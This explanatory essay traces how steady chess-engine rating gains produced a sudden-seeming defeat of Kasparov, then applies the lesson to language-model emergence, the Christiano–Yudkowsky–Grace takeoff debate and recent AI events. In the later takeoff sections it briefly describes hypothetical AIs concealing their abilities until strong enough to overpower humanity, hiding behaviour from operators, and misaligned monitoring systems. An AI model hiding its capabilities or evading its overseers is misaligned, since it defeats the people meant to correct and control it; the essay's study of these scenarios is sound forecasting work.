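Chess machines gained about 50 rating points a year for decades, but within fifteen months the champion went from winning a match against the best machine to losing one. Part of the explanation is arithmetic and would apply to any contest decided by matches. The rest lies in which games people noticed and what they thought skill at chess meant.

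### From ratings to verdicts

As a machine's rating rises, its expected score against a fixed opponent follows an S-shaped curve. Rearranging the Elo formula gives the rating difference D that goes with an expected score E:

D = 400 × log(E / (1 − E))

A machine's expected score is 10 per cent when it is rated 382 points below its opponent and 90 per cent when it is rated 382 points above. A machine that gains 50 points a year takes about 15 years to cover the 763 points between those ratings. Even in the middle of the range, where the curve is steepest, a year's progress adds only about 7 percentage points to the expected score, compared with about 3 near the 10 per cent mark. Someone who watched the champion play a hundred games against the best machine every year would have seen the champion's score fall gradually.

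A match is different because it turns a percentage into a win or a loss. Between equal players who draw half their games, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.354. The average over a match varies less, in proportion to the square root of the number of games. By a normal approximation, a player has a 90 per cent chance of winning when the expected score is 1.28 of these smaller deviations above one half:

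Six games: 1.28 × 0.354 / √6 ≈ 0.185, so E ≈ 0.685 and D ≈ 135

24 games: 1.28 × 0.354 / √24 ≈ 0.092, so E ≈ 0.592 and D ≈ 65

A machine's chance of winning a six-game match rises from 10 to 90 per cent as its rating goes from 135 points below its opponent's to 135 points above, a gain of 270 points that takes about five years. In a 24-game match, the traditional length for the world championship, the same increase in its chance takes 130 points, or about two and a half years.

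| Years before or after equality | Rating difference | Expected score per game | Chance of winning six-game match | Chance of winning 24-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 before | −300 | 15% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 before | −200 | 24% | 4% | under 1% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 17% | 3% |
| equal | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 after | +100 | 64% | 83% | 97% |
| 4 after | +200 | 76% | 96% | over 99% |

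The approximation ignores tied matches, in effect splitting them equally between the players, so it gives equally rated players a 50 per cent chance each instead of their 39 per cent chance of winning outright. An exact count that requires an outright win, with half the games drawn throughout, puts the change between 93 points below the champion and 144 above. That change takes 4.7 years, so the simplification makes little difference to its length.

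Repeated matches also tend to bring the machine's first win forward. Suppose the champion had played six games every year against a machine that started 120 points behind, as Deep Blue's 1996 score implied, and gained 50 points a year. Its chances of winning each of the first four matches would have been about 5, 15, 31 and 50 per cent. It would have had a 45 per cent chance of winning at least one of the first three, even though it would still have been 20 points weaker than the champion in the third. People who assume the machine became the stronger player when it first won a match will therefore quite often date the change too early.

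The mathematics here is secure, but the rate of progress is less certain. The Swedish list supports a gain of 50 points a year or slightly more between programs. Sonas found a gain of only about 30 points a year against people, which would lengthen the three periods to 25 years, nine years and a little over four years.

The steady rise in rating also doesn't fully explain the result in May 1997. Fifteen months of progress at 50 points a year would have raised Deep Blue's chance of winning from about 5 per cent to about 19. Either the machine improved faster than the trend, or Kasparov played below his rating, or IBM was lucky, and six games are too few to tell which.

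### Jones's "Horses"

The best-known recent statement of the idea is *Horses*, a December 2025 essay by Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. "Progress in chess was steady. Equivalence to humans was sudden," he wrote. He compared chess players to horses, which engines replaced within a generation after improving gradually for more than a century. A note on the website jzhao.xyz concludes from the essay that people who are far ahead barely notice something catching up with them, so they assume they have as much time left as it has already taken to get this close.

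Jones's rate of 50 points a year is about right, but his example implies a faster one. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. That would take a gain of 76 points a year. At 50 points a year, the machine gains 500 points in a decade, which raises its expected score from 19 to 81 per cent if the two sides are equal at the midpoint. The top program on the Swedish list gained 620 points between 2000 and 2010, partly because the testers moved to faster computers, but even that would raise the score only from 14 to 86 per cent.

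The larger problem is the starting date. In 2000 the Dutch chess federation let the program Fritz play in the national championship, where it shared third place with 7 points out of 11. Max Euwe Centrum's *Fritz zorgt voor opwinding bij Nederlands kampioenschap* (2020) reports that Fritz got two of those points because one player resigned after four moves in protest and another refused to play it. The standings on a chess database page, *Dutch Championship Tournament*, give Fritz five wins, two losses and four draws, so it scored 5 points in the nine contested games, and its opponents took 44 per cent. If they had been 90 per cent favourites, Fritz would have had less than one chance in a thousand of doing so well.

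Another program, Junior, entered a grandmaster tournament at Dortmund that July. According to a forum message that Hyatt (2000) answered the day after the event, Junior finished with an even score, although it lost to Kramnik. Two tournaments are a small sample, but wider results agree with them. Sonas wrote for ChessBase in 2003 that grandmasters rated from 2550 to 2700 scored 35 to 40 per cent against leading programs, and had scored about the same a few years earlier.

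The grandmaster's 90 per cent score against computers in Jones's example belongs nearer to 1990. Sonas estimated that in roughly 1993, a decade before he wrote, top grandmasters would have beaten the best computers by about 85 to 15. The second half of Jones's example is more plausible. If a grandmaster scored 40 per cent in 2000 and the machines then gained between 30 and 50 rating points a year, the grandmaster's score in 2010 would have been between 4 and 11 per cent. The whole reversal therefore took more like 15 to 20 years, about what the S-shaped curve predicts. "Sudden" describes the change in match outcomes reasonably well, but it exaggerates the change in the results of individual games.

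### The defeats before the champion's

A chess computer that improves steadily passes human players gradually. At 50 points a year, it takes twelve years to climb from a master's rating of 2200 to Kasparov's 2800, and it overtakes players at every level in between. Computers passed these players out of public view, most of them well before 1997.

In 1989 an interviewer reminded Kasparov that two leading grandmasters had already lost to machines, Lajos Portisch to Leonardo and Larsen to Deep Thought. In Winter's translation of the exchange, Kasparov still called the idea of a computer champion "Ridiculous!"

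Regular contests followed. Müller and Schaeffer record the scores of the Harvard Cup, in which American grandmasters played programs with 25 minutes each per game:

| Year | Computers' points | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2½ of 16 | 16% |
| 1991 | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| 1992 | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| 1993 | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| 1994 | 18½ of 48 | 39% |
| 1995 | 12½ of 36 | 35% |

The grandmasters won the cup every year, so a list of winners would show no progress. The shares imply a gain of about 180 points in six years, or 30 a year, close to Sonas's figure. That probably understates how much ordinary programs improved, because the 1989 machines included Deep Thought and Hitech, which had special hardware, while nearly all the later ones ran on small computers.

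The annual Aegon tournament in The Hague matched equal numbers of people and programs. People won by 53 to 43 in 1988. The programs finished ahead for the first time in 1993, by 98½ to 93½, then tied the next year and won the last three tournaments. Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups varied too much for year-to-year comparison, and many of the human players were well below grandmaster strength. Even so, a team of computers had beaten a team of people in a public event four years before Deep Blue won its match.

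The change could be abrupt at this level too. According to Sonas, before mid-2001 computers almost never finished an event against rated humans with four more wins than losses. Over the next two years or so, programs did at least that well in seven events in a row against players rated below 2550. The public had little reason to notice, since none of those players was the world champion.

It is well established that chess players knew of these earlier defeats, but the evidence that ignoring them caused the surprise is weaker. Kramnik had used programs since 1995 to check his analysis for blunders, and says the programs embarrassed even Kasparov. Yet in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he admits that he did not take computers too seriously and was sure Kasparov would win both matches. With that much exposure, he can't have been surprised because he didn't know that weaker players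 had lost, but he may have thought the champion was different.

Fritz also attracted attention at the Dutch championship, without playing the world champion. Its entry put the event on the front page of De Telegraaf, a national newspaper, and brought more television crews than ever before. But this was three years after Deep Blue's victory, and much of the interest was in whether a machine should be allowed to compete for a national title.

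### Few readings, and private work

Even people who cared only about the champion had little to go on, because Kasparov played the best machine at a slow time limit only in October 1989, February 1996 and May 1997. At 50 points a year, the machines would have gained more than 300 points between the first two dates, with no public game of this kind to show it. With only three observations in eight years, a steady rise looks like a series of sudden jumps.

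IBM's secrecy, which began before the first match, made the last step harder to see. Kasparov learned through a leak that the team had played two more training games in December 1995. He asked for the moves, and even to play test games himself, but Chabris reports that Tan politely refused. The full Deep Blue had played only six public games when the rematch began.

How much the hidden work mattered is uncertain. The scores of the two matches imply that Deep Blue gained 178 points on Kasparov, and its extra speed, which was public knowledge, accounts for only about 39 of them. If the scores were exact, the other 140 or so points, nearly three years of ordinary progress, would be due to new chess knowledge and better preparation. But the error in each match is larger than 140 points, so the true figure could be close to zero. The secrecy is well documented, and it clearly deprived experts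 of evidence they would have used, but it can hardly explain the reaction of people who had never followed the machine's games.

### A win mistaken for a margin

Kasparov's 4–2 victory in Philadelphia reassured people, and most experts expected him to do at least as well in the rematch. They took the result as a sign that he was better, but the lead it implied equaled only about two and a half years of average progress by the machines.

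Earlier human wins had encouraged the same mistake. In February 1990 Karpov beat Deep Thought in 65 moves in an exhibition game at Harvard, as nearly everyone expected. The game was recorded simply as a loss for the machine, but Müller's analysis shows that it could have drawn the ending at several points, the last only a few moves before it resigned. Three years later Larsen got his revenge on the IBM team by beating a prototype of Deep Blue 2½–1½ in Copenhagen, with one win and three draws. He then said, correctly, that it was nonsense to think a machine could beat Kasparov in 1994, and added, "Maybe in twenty more years." A one-point win in such a short match was poor support for that estimate, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later.

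This is stronger evidence about experts than about the public, because experts left dated forecasts that can be compared with the previous result. Newspapers printed reassuring stories in 1996, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the people shocked in 1997 had read them.

### Why one result carried so much meaning

Chess had stood for intelligence since before computers existed. In the eighteenth century, crowds went to see the Turk, a supposed chess automaton with a player hidden inside. When the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1949 how a computer could play chess, he conceded that the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for attacking more significant ones. AI Impacts cites his remark as an example of how closely people connected chess with artificial intelligence. It also counts 20 mentions of chess in Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing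 lecture, a survey of what their field had learned.

If chess measures thinking, then a machine that wins at chess has moved into the category of things that think, and it can't do that gradually. Kasparov said he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the chess table" during the 1996 match, even though he won it.

Draughts offers a rough comparison. Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's team built in Alberta, came second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in the 1990 United States championship. It lost a 40-game match to him in 1992 by four wins to two, then took the man-machine title in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. Tinsley was at least as dominant in draughts as Kasparov was in chess, but Chinook's title never became as famous as Deep Blue's win. The obvious difference is that few people regarded draughts as the height of human thought. However, Tinsley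 withdrew from the 1994 match through illness after six draws, and Chinook had no company like IBM to publicise it, so the games' different prestige may not be the only reason.

Plenty of evidence shows that people attached this meaning to chess, but that meaning explains the size of the reaction better than its timing. In 2010 Kasparov wrote of "the critical years in which computers challenged, then surpassed" human players. His description of a change over years fits the rating record better than the single afternoon most people remember.

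### The same argument about language models

AI researchers have since had a similar dispute about language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and noted that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted them.

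Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token (a word or part of one) is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of credit is p to the tenth power. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.1 to 11 per cent. On a small test, that whole range looks like failure. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 then lifts the score to 90 per cent.

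"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models with partial credit, and the apparent jumps in ability as models grew mostly became smooth slopes. In BIG-Bench, a large public set of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. Similarly, a small change in playing strength can reverse the result of a chess match.

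Wei answered in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that for many tasks people want the exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and partial credit may be smooth only because it measures something nobody needs. I think this objection is right about which score matters, but Schaeffer's team had made a claim about the ability underlying the score.

Du and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so the scoring method can't explain every jump.

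Two papers from 2025 weakened the contrast between smooth and sudden improvement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. Near the apparent jump, some copies had learned the task and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, although any single copy could seem to change abruptly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks in which one mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore has a very large practical effect, however performance is scored.

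How to predict sudden jumps in ability is still unresolved. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller model size. From this they could sometimes predict when models without the extra training would improve, up to about four times the computing power ahead. That is roughly a year's notice at the rate developers have been increasing computing power. Levy's chess graph gave eleven years' notice, with an error of three years.

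## 2015 to 2021: the dispute over whether gradual progress gives warning

In 1989, David Levy set aside his own rating graph when he forecast the date of a machine chess champion. Between 2015 and 2021, a few writers on AI disagreed about whether people would similarly disregard signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They argued about whether progress would be smooth and, separately, whether smooth progress would lead anyone to prepare.

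### Grace on chess

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015) used chess as evidence against the common view that AI would match Einstein almost immediately after matching an ordinary person, since Einstein's brain was much like anyone else's. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and comparable progress in backgammon took about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually, and the quick cases she could think of were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. A general system would combine many skills that improve at different times, so she saw no reason for its overall performance to rise much faster than the separate skills had.

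She also gave reasons why general AI might be different. Better hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess, while general AI might depend on new algorithms or more training data. Human intelligence might also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Her rough calculation starts from the spread of brain sizes, which have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent:

log 2 / log 1.1 ≈ 7 standard deviations in one doubling of brain size

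The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so doubling brain size would add roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace estimated that this would add about 300 chess rating points, using an estimate she called unjustified from a book on chess talent. Doubling the hardware gave chess programs only 30 to 60 points.

The difference affects how much warning people would get. Going from a beginner's rating of 800 to Kasparov's 2800 takes 2,000 points. At 300 points per doubling, a machine needs about seven doublings, which take 10 to 13 years if computer speed doubles every 18 to 24 months. At 60 points per doubling, it needs 33 doublings, which take at least 50 years without help from better software. An AI that scaled as Grace guessed brains do could therefore cover in little more than a decade the range that took chess programs four decades. She treated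 the whole calculation as only suggestive.

A reader added in a comment under her post that chess champions differ from beginners in years of practice as well as in talent. If practice accounts for most of the gap, the slow progress of chess programs does not show how long AI would take to cross the range of human general ability, which may be much narrower.

Her comparison with Go soon looked weaker. In January 2015 Go programs were improving gradually and had not reached the level of the best players. The following year AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's leading professionals, much sooner than one would have expected from the earlier programs. So the smooth progress seen in chess did not hold even in Go, the nearest comparable game.

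### Christiano's case for visible precursors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the full version, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version earlier. If it is nearly as useful, it will already have large effects. He applied this to AGI and made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

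World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent:

2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

Anyone who follows economic statistics would notice growth at that rate. So Christiano expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world that other AI had already disrupted, where "probably everyone is already freaking out". But such growth does not imply that people would react this way, and he gave much less argument for the reaction than for the growth.

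The main objection to Christiano's view of growth concerned chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build power stations, so a modest change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave large, easy gains untouched for a long time. He argued that AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and should find such gains earlier, while they are still small.

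In the chat transcripts that make up Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), countered that the human case at least proves such a jump is possible, because a few genetic changes opened up many kinds of work at once. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

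### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky had already argued that people would fail to respond even to real signs of danger. MIRI (2017) published his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on 13 October. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke.

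Yudkowsky concluded that each student was afraid of looking foolish and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows there is an alarm and knows that everyone else knows it, so people can leave without embarrassment. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but people can disagree about what it means.

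He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be arguable in the same way, and cited Deep Blue as one example. Some people had thought that a machine champion would require progress towards general intelligence. When the machine won by methods that did not generalise, observers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had supposed. He thought this would happen repeatedly, because the impressive tasks that machines perform first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people have most overestimated.

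Yudkowsky's historical cases concern people who were close to an invention and still misjudged it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

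Chess is a fairly direct counterexample. Levy's graph and the median forecast in the Edmonton survey were both made at least eight years before the 1997 match, and both came within about three years of its date. Hsu and Berliner expected a machine champion too early, which is the opposite of Wright and Fermi's error. But Levy had a numerical scale that already included the human champion. Nobody had a comparable scale for flight or nuclear fission, and there isn't one for AGI.

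Without such a scale, forecasts can depend heavily on wording. Yudkowsky cited a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, led by Grace. Some of the researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others answered a similar question about automating every occupation, and their combined forecast gave the same odds within 121 years.

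### Four claims that people run together

The view that gradual progress gives warning includes at least four claims: progress is smooth on some measure, someone tracks that measure while it still matters, the people in a position to act believe what it implies, and they have enough time to act. Christiano's argument is mostly about smoothness and Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about belief, so each could be right about his own subject.

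The chess record bears on the four claims very unequally:

| Claim | Evidence from chess |
|---|---|
| Progress is smooth on some measure | Strong for play between programs, with no ten-year jump on the Swedish list; weaker for play against people |
| Someone is tracking the measure | Strong: testers published ratings for years, and Levy projected a date from them in 1986 |
| Those who could act believe it | Mixed: the typical expert forecast was close, but Levy, Hyatt and Kasparov all expected longer than the trend implied |
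| They have time to act | Hardly tested: there were years of notice, but little that anyone needed to do |

The chance that all four hold can be much lower than the chance that any one does. As an illustration, if each has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 41 per cent. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything Christiano wrote about growth and still doubt that the world would be ready.

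### Who chooses the measure, and when?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole gradualist argument on the grounds that nearly any history contains some quantity that rose smoothly, and a historian who knows the ending can find it. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he predicted that even as the world ended there might be smooth trend lines that somebody could point to afterwards.

The complaint largely doesn't apply to chess. Elo designed the rating scale for people, well before any program played well enough for its rating to be interesting, and the forecasters used it in advance. Grace's 2015 post reproduces a graph, apparently drawn before 1993, of chess programs rising through the human levels. Everything to the right of the point marked "now" was a projection, and she judged it approximately correct.

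Unlike most measures of AI, the rating scale also showed directly how close a program was to beating the champion. People already held ratings at every level from beginner to champion, so anyone could find out what a program rated 2500 could do, and the Elo formula converted its remaining gap to the champion into a chance of winning.

Language models have no such conversion. In the comments on Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the test had not shown where on the trend a model would become useful. People had learned only by building the systems that a model scoring 0.95 was a toy and one scoring 0.80 could do real work. Yudkowsky added that such a trend could have served as a warning only if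 someone had already watched the same history unfold on other planets.

Christiano thought this let Yudkowsky off too easily. He offered to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any current benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something better if those were the wrong things to measure. His offer is a good answer to the charge of choosing a measure afterwards, because a prediction made today can turn out wrong. It is a weaker answer to Gwern, since jobs and revenue might rise smoothly while a dangerous ability appeared at some unknown point.

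Even a perfectly smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear pile, where each neutron released leads on average to some number of further neutrons. At 0.999 the reaction dies out, and one starting neutron leads to about 1,000 in total:

1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI might behave like a nuclear chain reaction. When the neutron multiplication factor rises by 0.2 per cent, from 0.999 to 1.001, the number of neutrons, which had been falling, grows until something else stops it. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is good at it, and so to give warning. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the interval could be a month or even an hour.

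### Steady work behind closed doors

Yudkowsky thought that most people, like Wilbur Wright's neighbours, have less information about a coming invention than its inventors do. They judge how far off it is from what they know themselves, but its date depends on what the people on the leading project know. Yudkowsky suggested that while Fermi's pile was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, physicists outside the project probably still thought such a pile was decades away.

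IBM's private work between the two Kasparov matches fits this description quite well. IBM kept the work secret for commercial and sporting reasons, and an AI company that expected a large advantage from being ahead might have stronger reasons for secrecy.

Alexander also describes a case in which the system conceals its progress. His hypothetical AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to overpower humanity, so its best plan is to appear less capable than it is for a year. Deep Blue could not hide its strength, so its record can't show whether people would detect a system that hid its abilities.

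Those who think gradual progress gives warning can reasonably reply that the shock of newspaper readers in 1997 may not matter, because the people who need warning about AI are those who build and regulate it. In chess, the builders were the least surprised group.

This reply depends on insiders judging well. Wright and Fermi were insiders and still misjudged their own fields, and Yudkowsky thought AI developers could see a warning and misread it. A fairly weak system might, for example, learn to avoid behaviour that its operators would notice and dislike. The operators might be pleased that it behaved so well, although the same skill in a stronger system would amount to hiding from them. Chess offers no evidence about regulators, because no government decision depended on when Kasparov would lose.

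### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and published a long reply to the other half on 9 September 2021. She denied that people usually escape danger through a single unmistakable signal. They don't always do so even in fires. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was ringing, and people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed where they were.

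In her account, fire alarms get people to leave in several ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, someone in charge will be annoyed at anyone who stays inside. An alarm also gives cautious people a reason to leave other than their own nervousness. Each of these can work partially, or on only some people, without the whole group suddenly reaching common knowledge.

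She thought concern normally builds through conversation. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this down but does not stop it, and everyone who speaks up makes it easier for the next person. She advised people to correct for the bias towards seeming calm and to keep reading the evidence as it changed, instead of deciding that no sign could ever be clear enough.

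Two of her historical cases fit this well. Smaller groups were already worried about certain industrial gases and investigating them before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that the gases were depleting the ozone layer. Several countries then banned them. Biologists likewise held a conference at Asilomar on the risks of recombining DNA after concern had spread from a few people, though some scientists opposed it to the end.

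When Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader commented that the evidence for coordination before a disaster was "remarkably slim". The reader listed Covid-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor accident and continuing global warming. These cases show that gradual concern doesn't reliably work, but Grace had not claimed that it did. She had said that the process looked unhealthy and possibly not up to the task. Neither list is a fair sample, so they can't show how often societies act in time.

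The original experiment doesn't clearly support Yudkowsky's explanation either. As Grace notes, the students who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid of embarrassment. Some took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been unaware of their real motives, but explaining away a signal describes what they did at least as well as fear of embarrassment does.

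Chess players also explained away signals such as Larsen's loss to Deep Thought, and Levy and Hyatt discounted the ratings because they knew of particular things programs could not do. Fear of seeming alarmist does not seem to explain either reaction. If experts are more likely to discount a trend than to hide their worry about it, making concern respectable would not be enough to make them act.

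Grace's most practical observation was that people build fire alarms. Someone chose a level of smoke, connected it to a siren and decided in advance what everyone should do, when caution did not imply fear. The Swedish list was only a detector, measuring the programs' strength with no agreed response at any rating. Her argument suggests that institutions could build part of the missing signal for AI.

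### Nothing was at stake

No one needed to evacuate, pass a law or retrain when a machine became chess champion, so the lack of preparation in 1997 may show only that there was nothing to prepare for. People can reasonably ignore a trend that will not affect them. This is a serious objection to drawing any lesson from Deep Blue about how the public behaves in an emergency, and nothing in the rating record refutes it.

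A few people did have something at stake. Kasparov could lose his reputation and a large prize, and Levy could lose his bet. Both planned their play around the machine's weaknesses, which supports the view that people respond when the result matters to them. Kasparov's stake in the match made him careful, but he still misjudged the machine's strength.

The evidence from the smoke experiment has the same weakness. Grace pointed out that such experiments are never dangerous. Unless the students believed they might be in danger, the results don't show that groups react too little to it, and the students might behave differently in a real fire.

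Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed Covid-19, a case with high stakes. Yudkowsky called the pandemic a smooth process that came in fairly predictable waves. He said governments were alarmed, yet they let regulators work slowly and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. He used this against Christiano's picture of a world already in alarm, since people can be frightened and still not do what those who saw the danger early would want. Grace saw concern about Covid rise and fall, with very large differences between individuals and no moment when nearly everyone agreed.

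The pandemic therefore weakens the hope that high stakes alone would produce a good response, but it is a poor match for AI in other respects. Infections double within days or weeks, and everyone already knew what a disease was. Yudkowsky also judged governments by whether they took the measures he favoured, which is a stricter test than whether they did anything useful.

He gave another example in which the cause may have been continuous but the reaction was not. A small plane might have hit a building and killed far fewer people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote, but the world's response would still have jumped on the day of the attacks. On this view, a society may not respond at all to smaller events and still respond very strongly to the disaster they lead up to.

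### Gradual and fast

Progress can be continuous and still too fast to react to. Alexander made this point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicts AI will go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent in about three years, with clearly superhuman AI following within another year.

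In chess, four years of progress added about 200 rating points, roughly the difference between a master and an international master. In Davidson's model, AI goes most of the way from useful assistant to something beyond any person in the same time. Such progress could be smooth and still leave less time than a government often takes to pass and enforce a law. Christiano's prediction would also be right if output doubled over four years and then doubled again in the next year. In that case, the first year of unmistakable growth would have come only four years before the second doubling began.

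Faster economic growth might also come too late to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky expected regulation and reluctance to adopt AI to keep much of its ability out of the economy, so output could stay on trend until very near the end. Self-driving cars, for example, might work for years before regulators allowed ordinary people to buy them. The precursors that Christiano expected people to see would then exist in laboratories but not show up in the economic figures most people watch.

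In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett had tried to clarify what gradualists were claiming. He defined continuous takeoff as progress roughly in line with past trends, in which no single project suddenly gets far ahead of the others. This has a safety advantage, because each new system is only slightly more capable than the ones people use to monitor it. A commenter on the post agreed that it would give more warning, since some weaker systems would probably misbehave early. But if the usual way of building AI produced systems with the wrong aims, most of the monitoring systems would eventually have the wrong aims too, and developers could no longer rely on them to shut down the rest.

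How much time a warning sign leaves matters as much as whether it appears. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had suggested watching for "canaries", early achievements that would show human-level AI was near. The forum reply *New article from Oren Etzioni* asked whether there would be ample time between the canaries and AGI itself. If not, waiting for them would mean starting to prepare too late. We can't infer the length of that gap from the four decades of chess progress Grace described, because she gave reasons to think general AI might pass through the human range much faster.

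A slower takeoff would not necessarily be easier to handle, either. Alexander ends his summary with a comment by Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. When many systems are changing the world at once, a plan made at the start may no longer fit the situation by the time anyone can carry it out.

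## 2022 to 2026: public alarm and trend measures in general AI

Few people outside the field had used a language model when Yudkowsky, Christiano and Grace were arguing. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* credits the chatbot with starting the current AI boom. OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models early that year, so the technology had been improving for some time before the public suddenly encountered it. About a year after ChatGPT's release, the British government set up an institute to test advanced models.

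### DeepSeek and the cost curve

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and seemed to have cost far less to build. Technology shares fell sharply. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, responded with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend.

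DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* gives his arithmetic, which concerns V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Amodei put the usual fall in training costs at about fourfold a year, and the American models he used for comparison were about a year old. He also judged V3 to be worse than they were, by an amount worth another factor of two:

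4 × 2 = 8

On this reckoning, a model that cost one eighth as much to train would have been "totally normal".

The factor of two was Amodei's own estimate, and he was a competitor of DeepSeek who was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His calculation also covers only the cost of V3. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on a discussion site, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a related model. The team behind a well-known reasoning test considered R1-Zero more significant than R1.

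Amodei attributed the market's reaction to DeepSeek being Chinese. If he was right, investors could not have foreseen the shock from the cost curve, because a trend in costs doesn't show which company will reach the next point on it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in April and May 2026. By then the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had published a report on AI trends. In a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on how fast AI was advancing.

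AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported this as a warning about the speed of AI development. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

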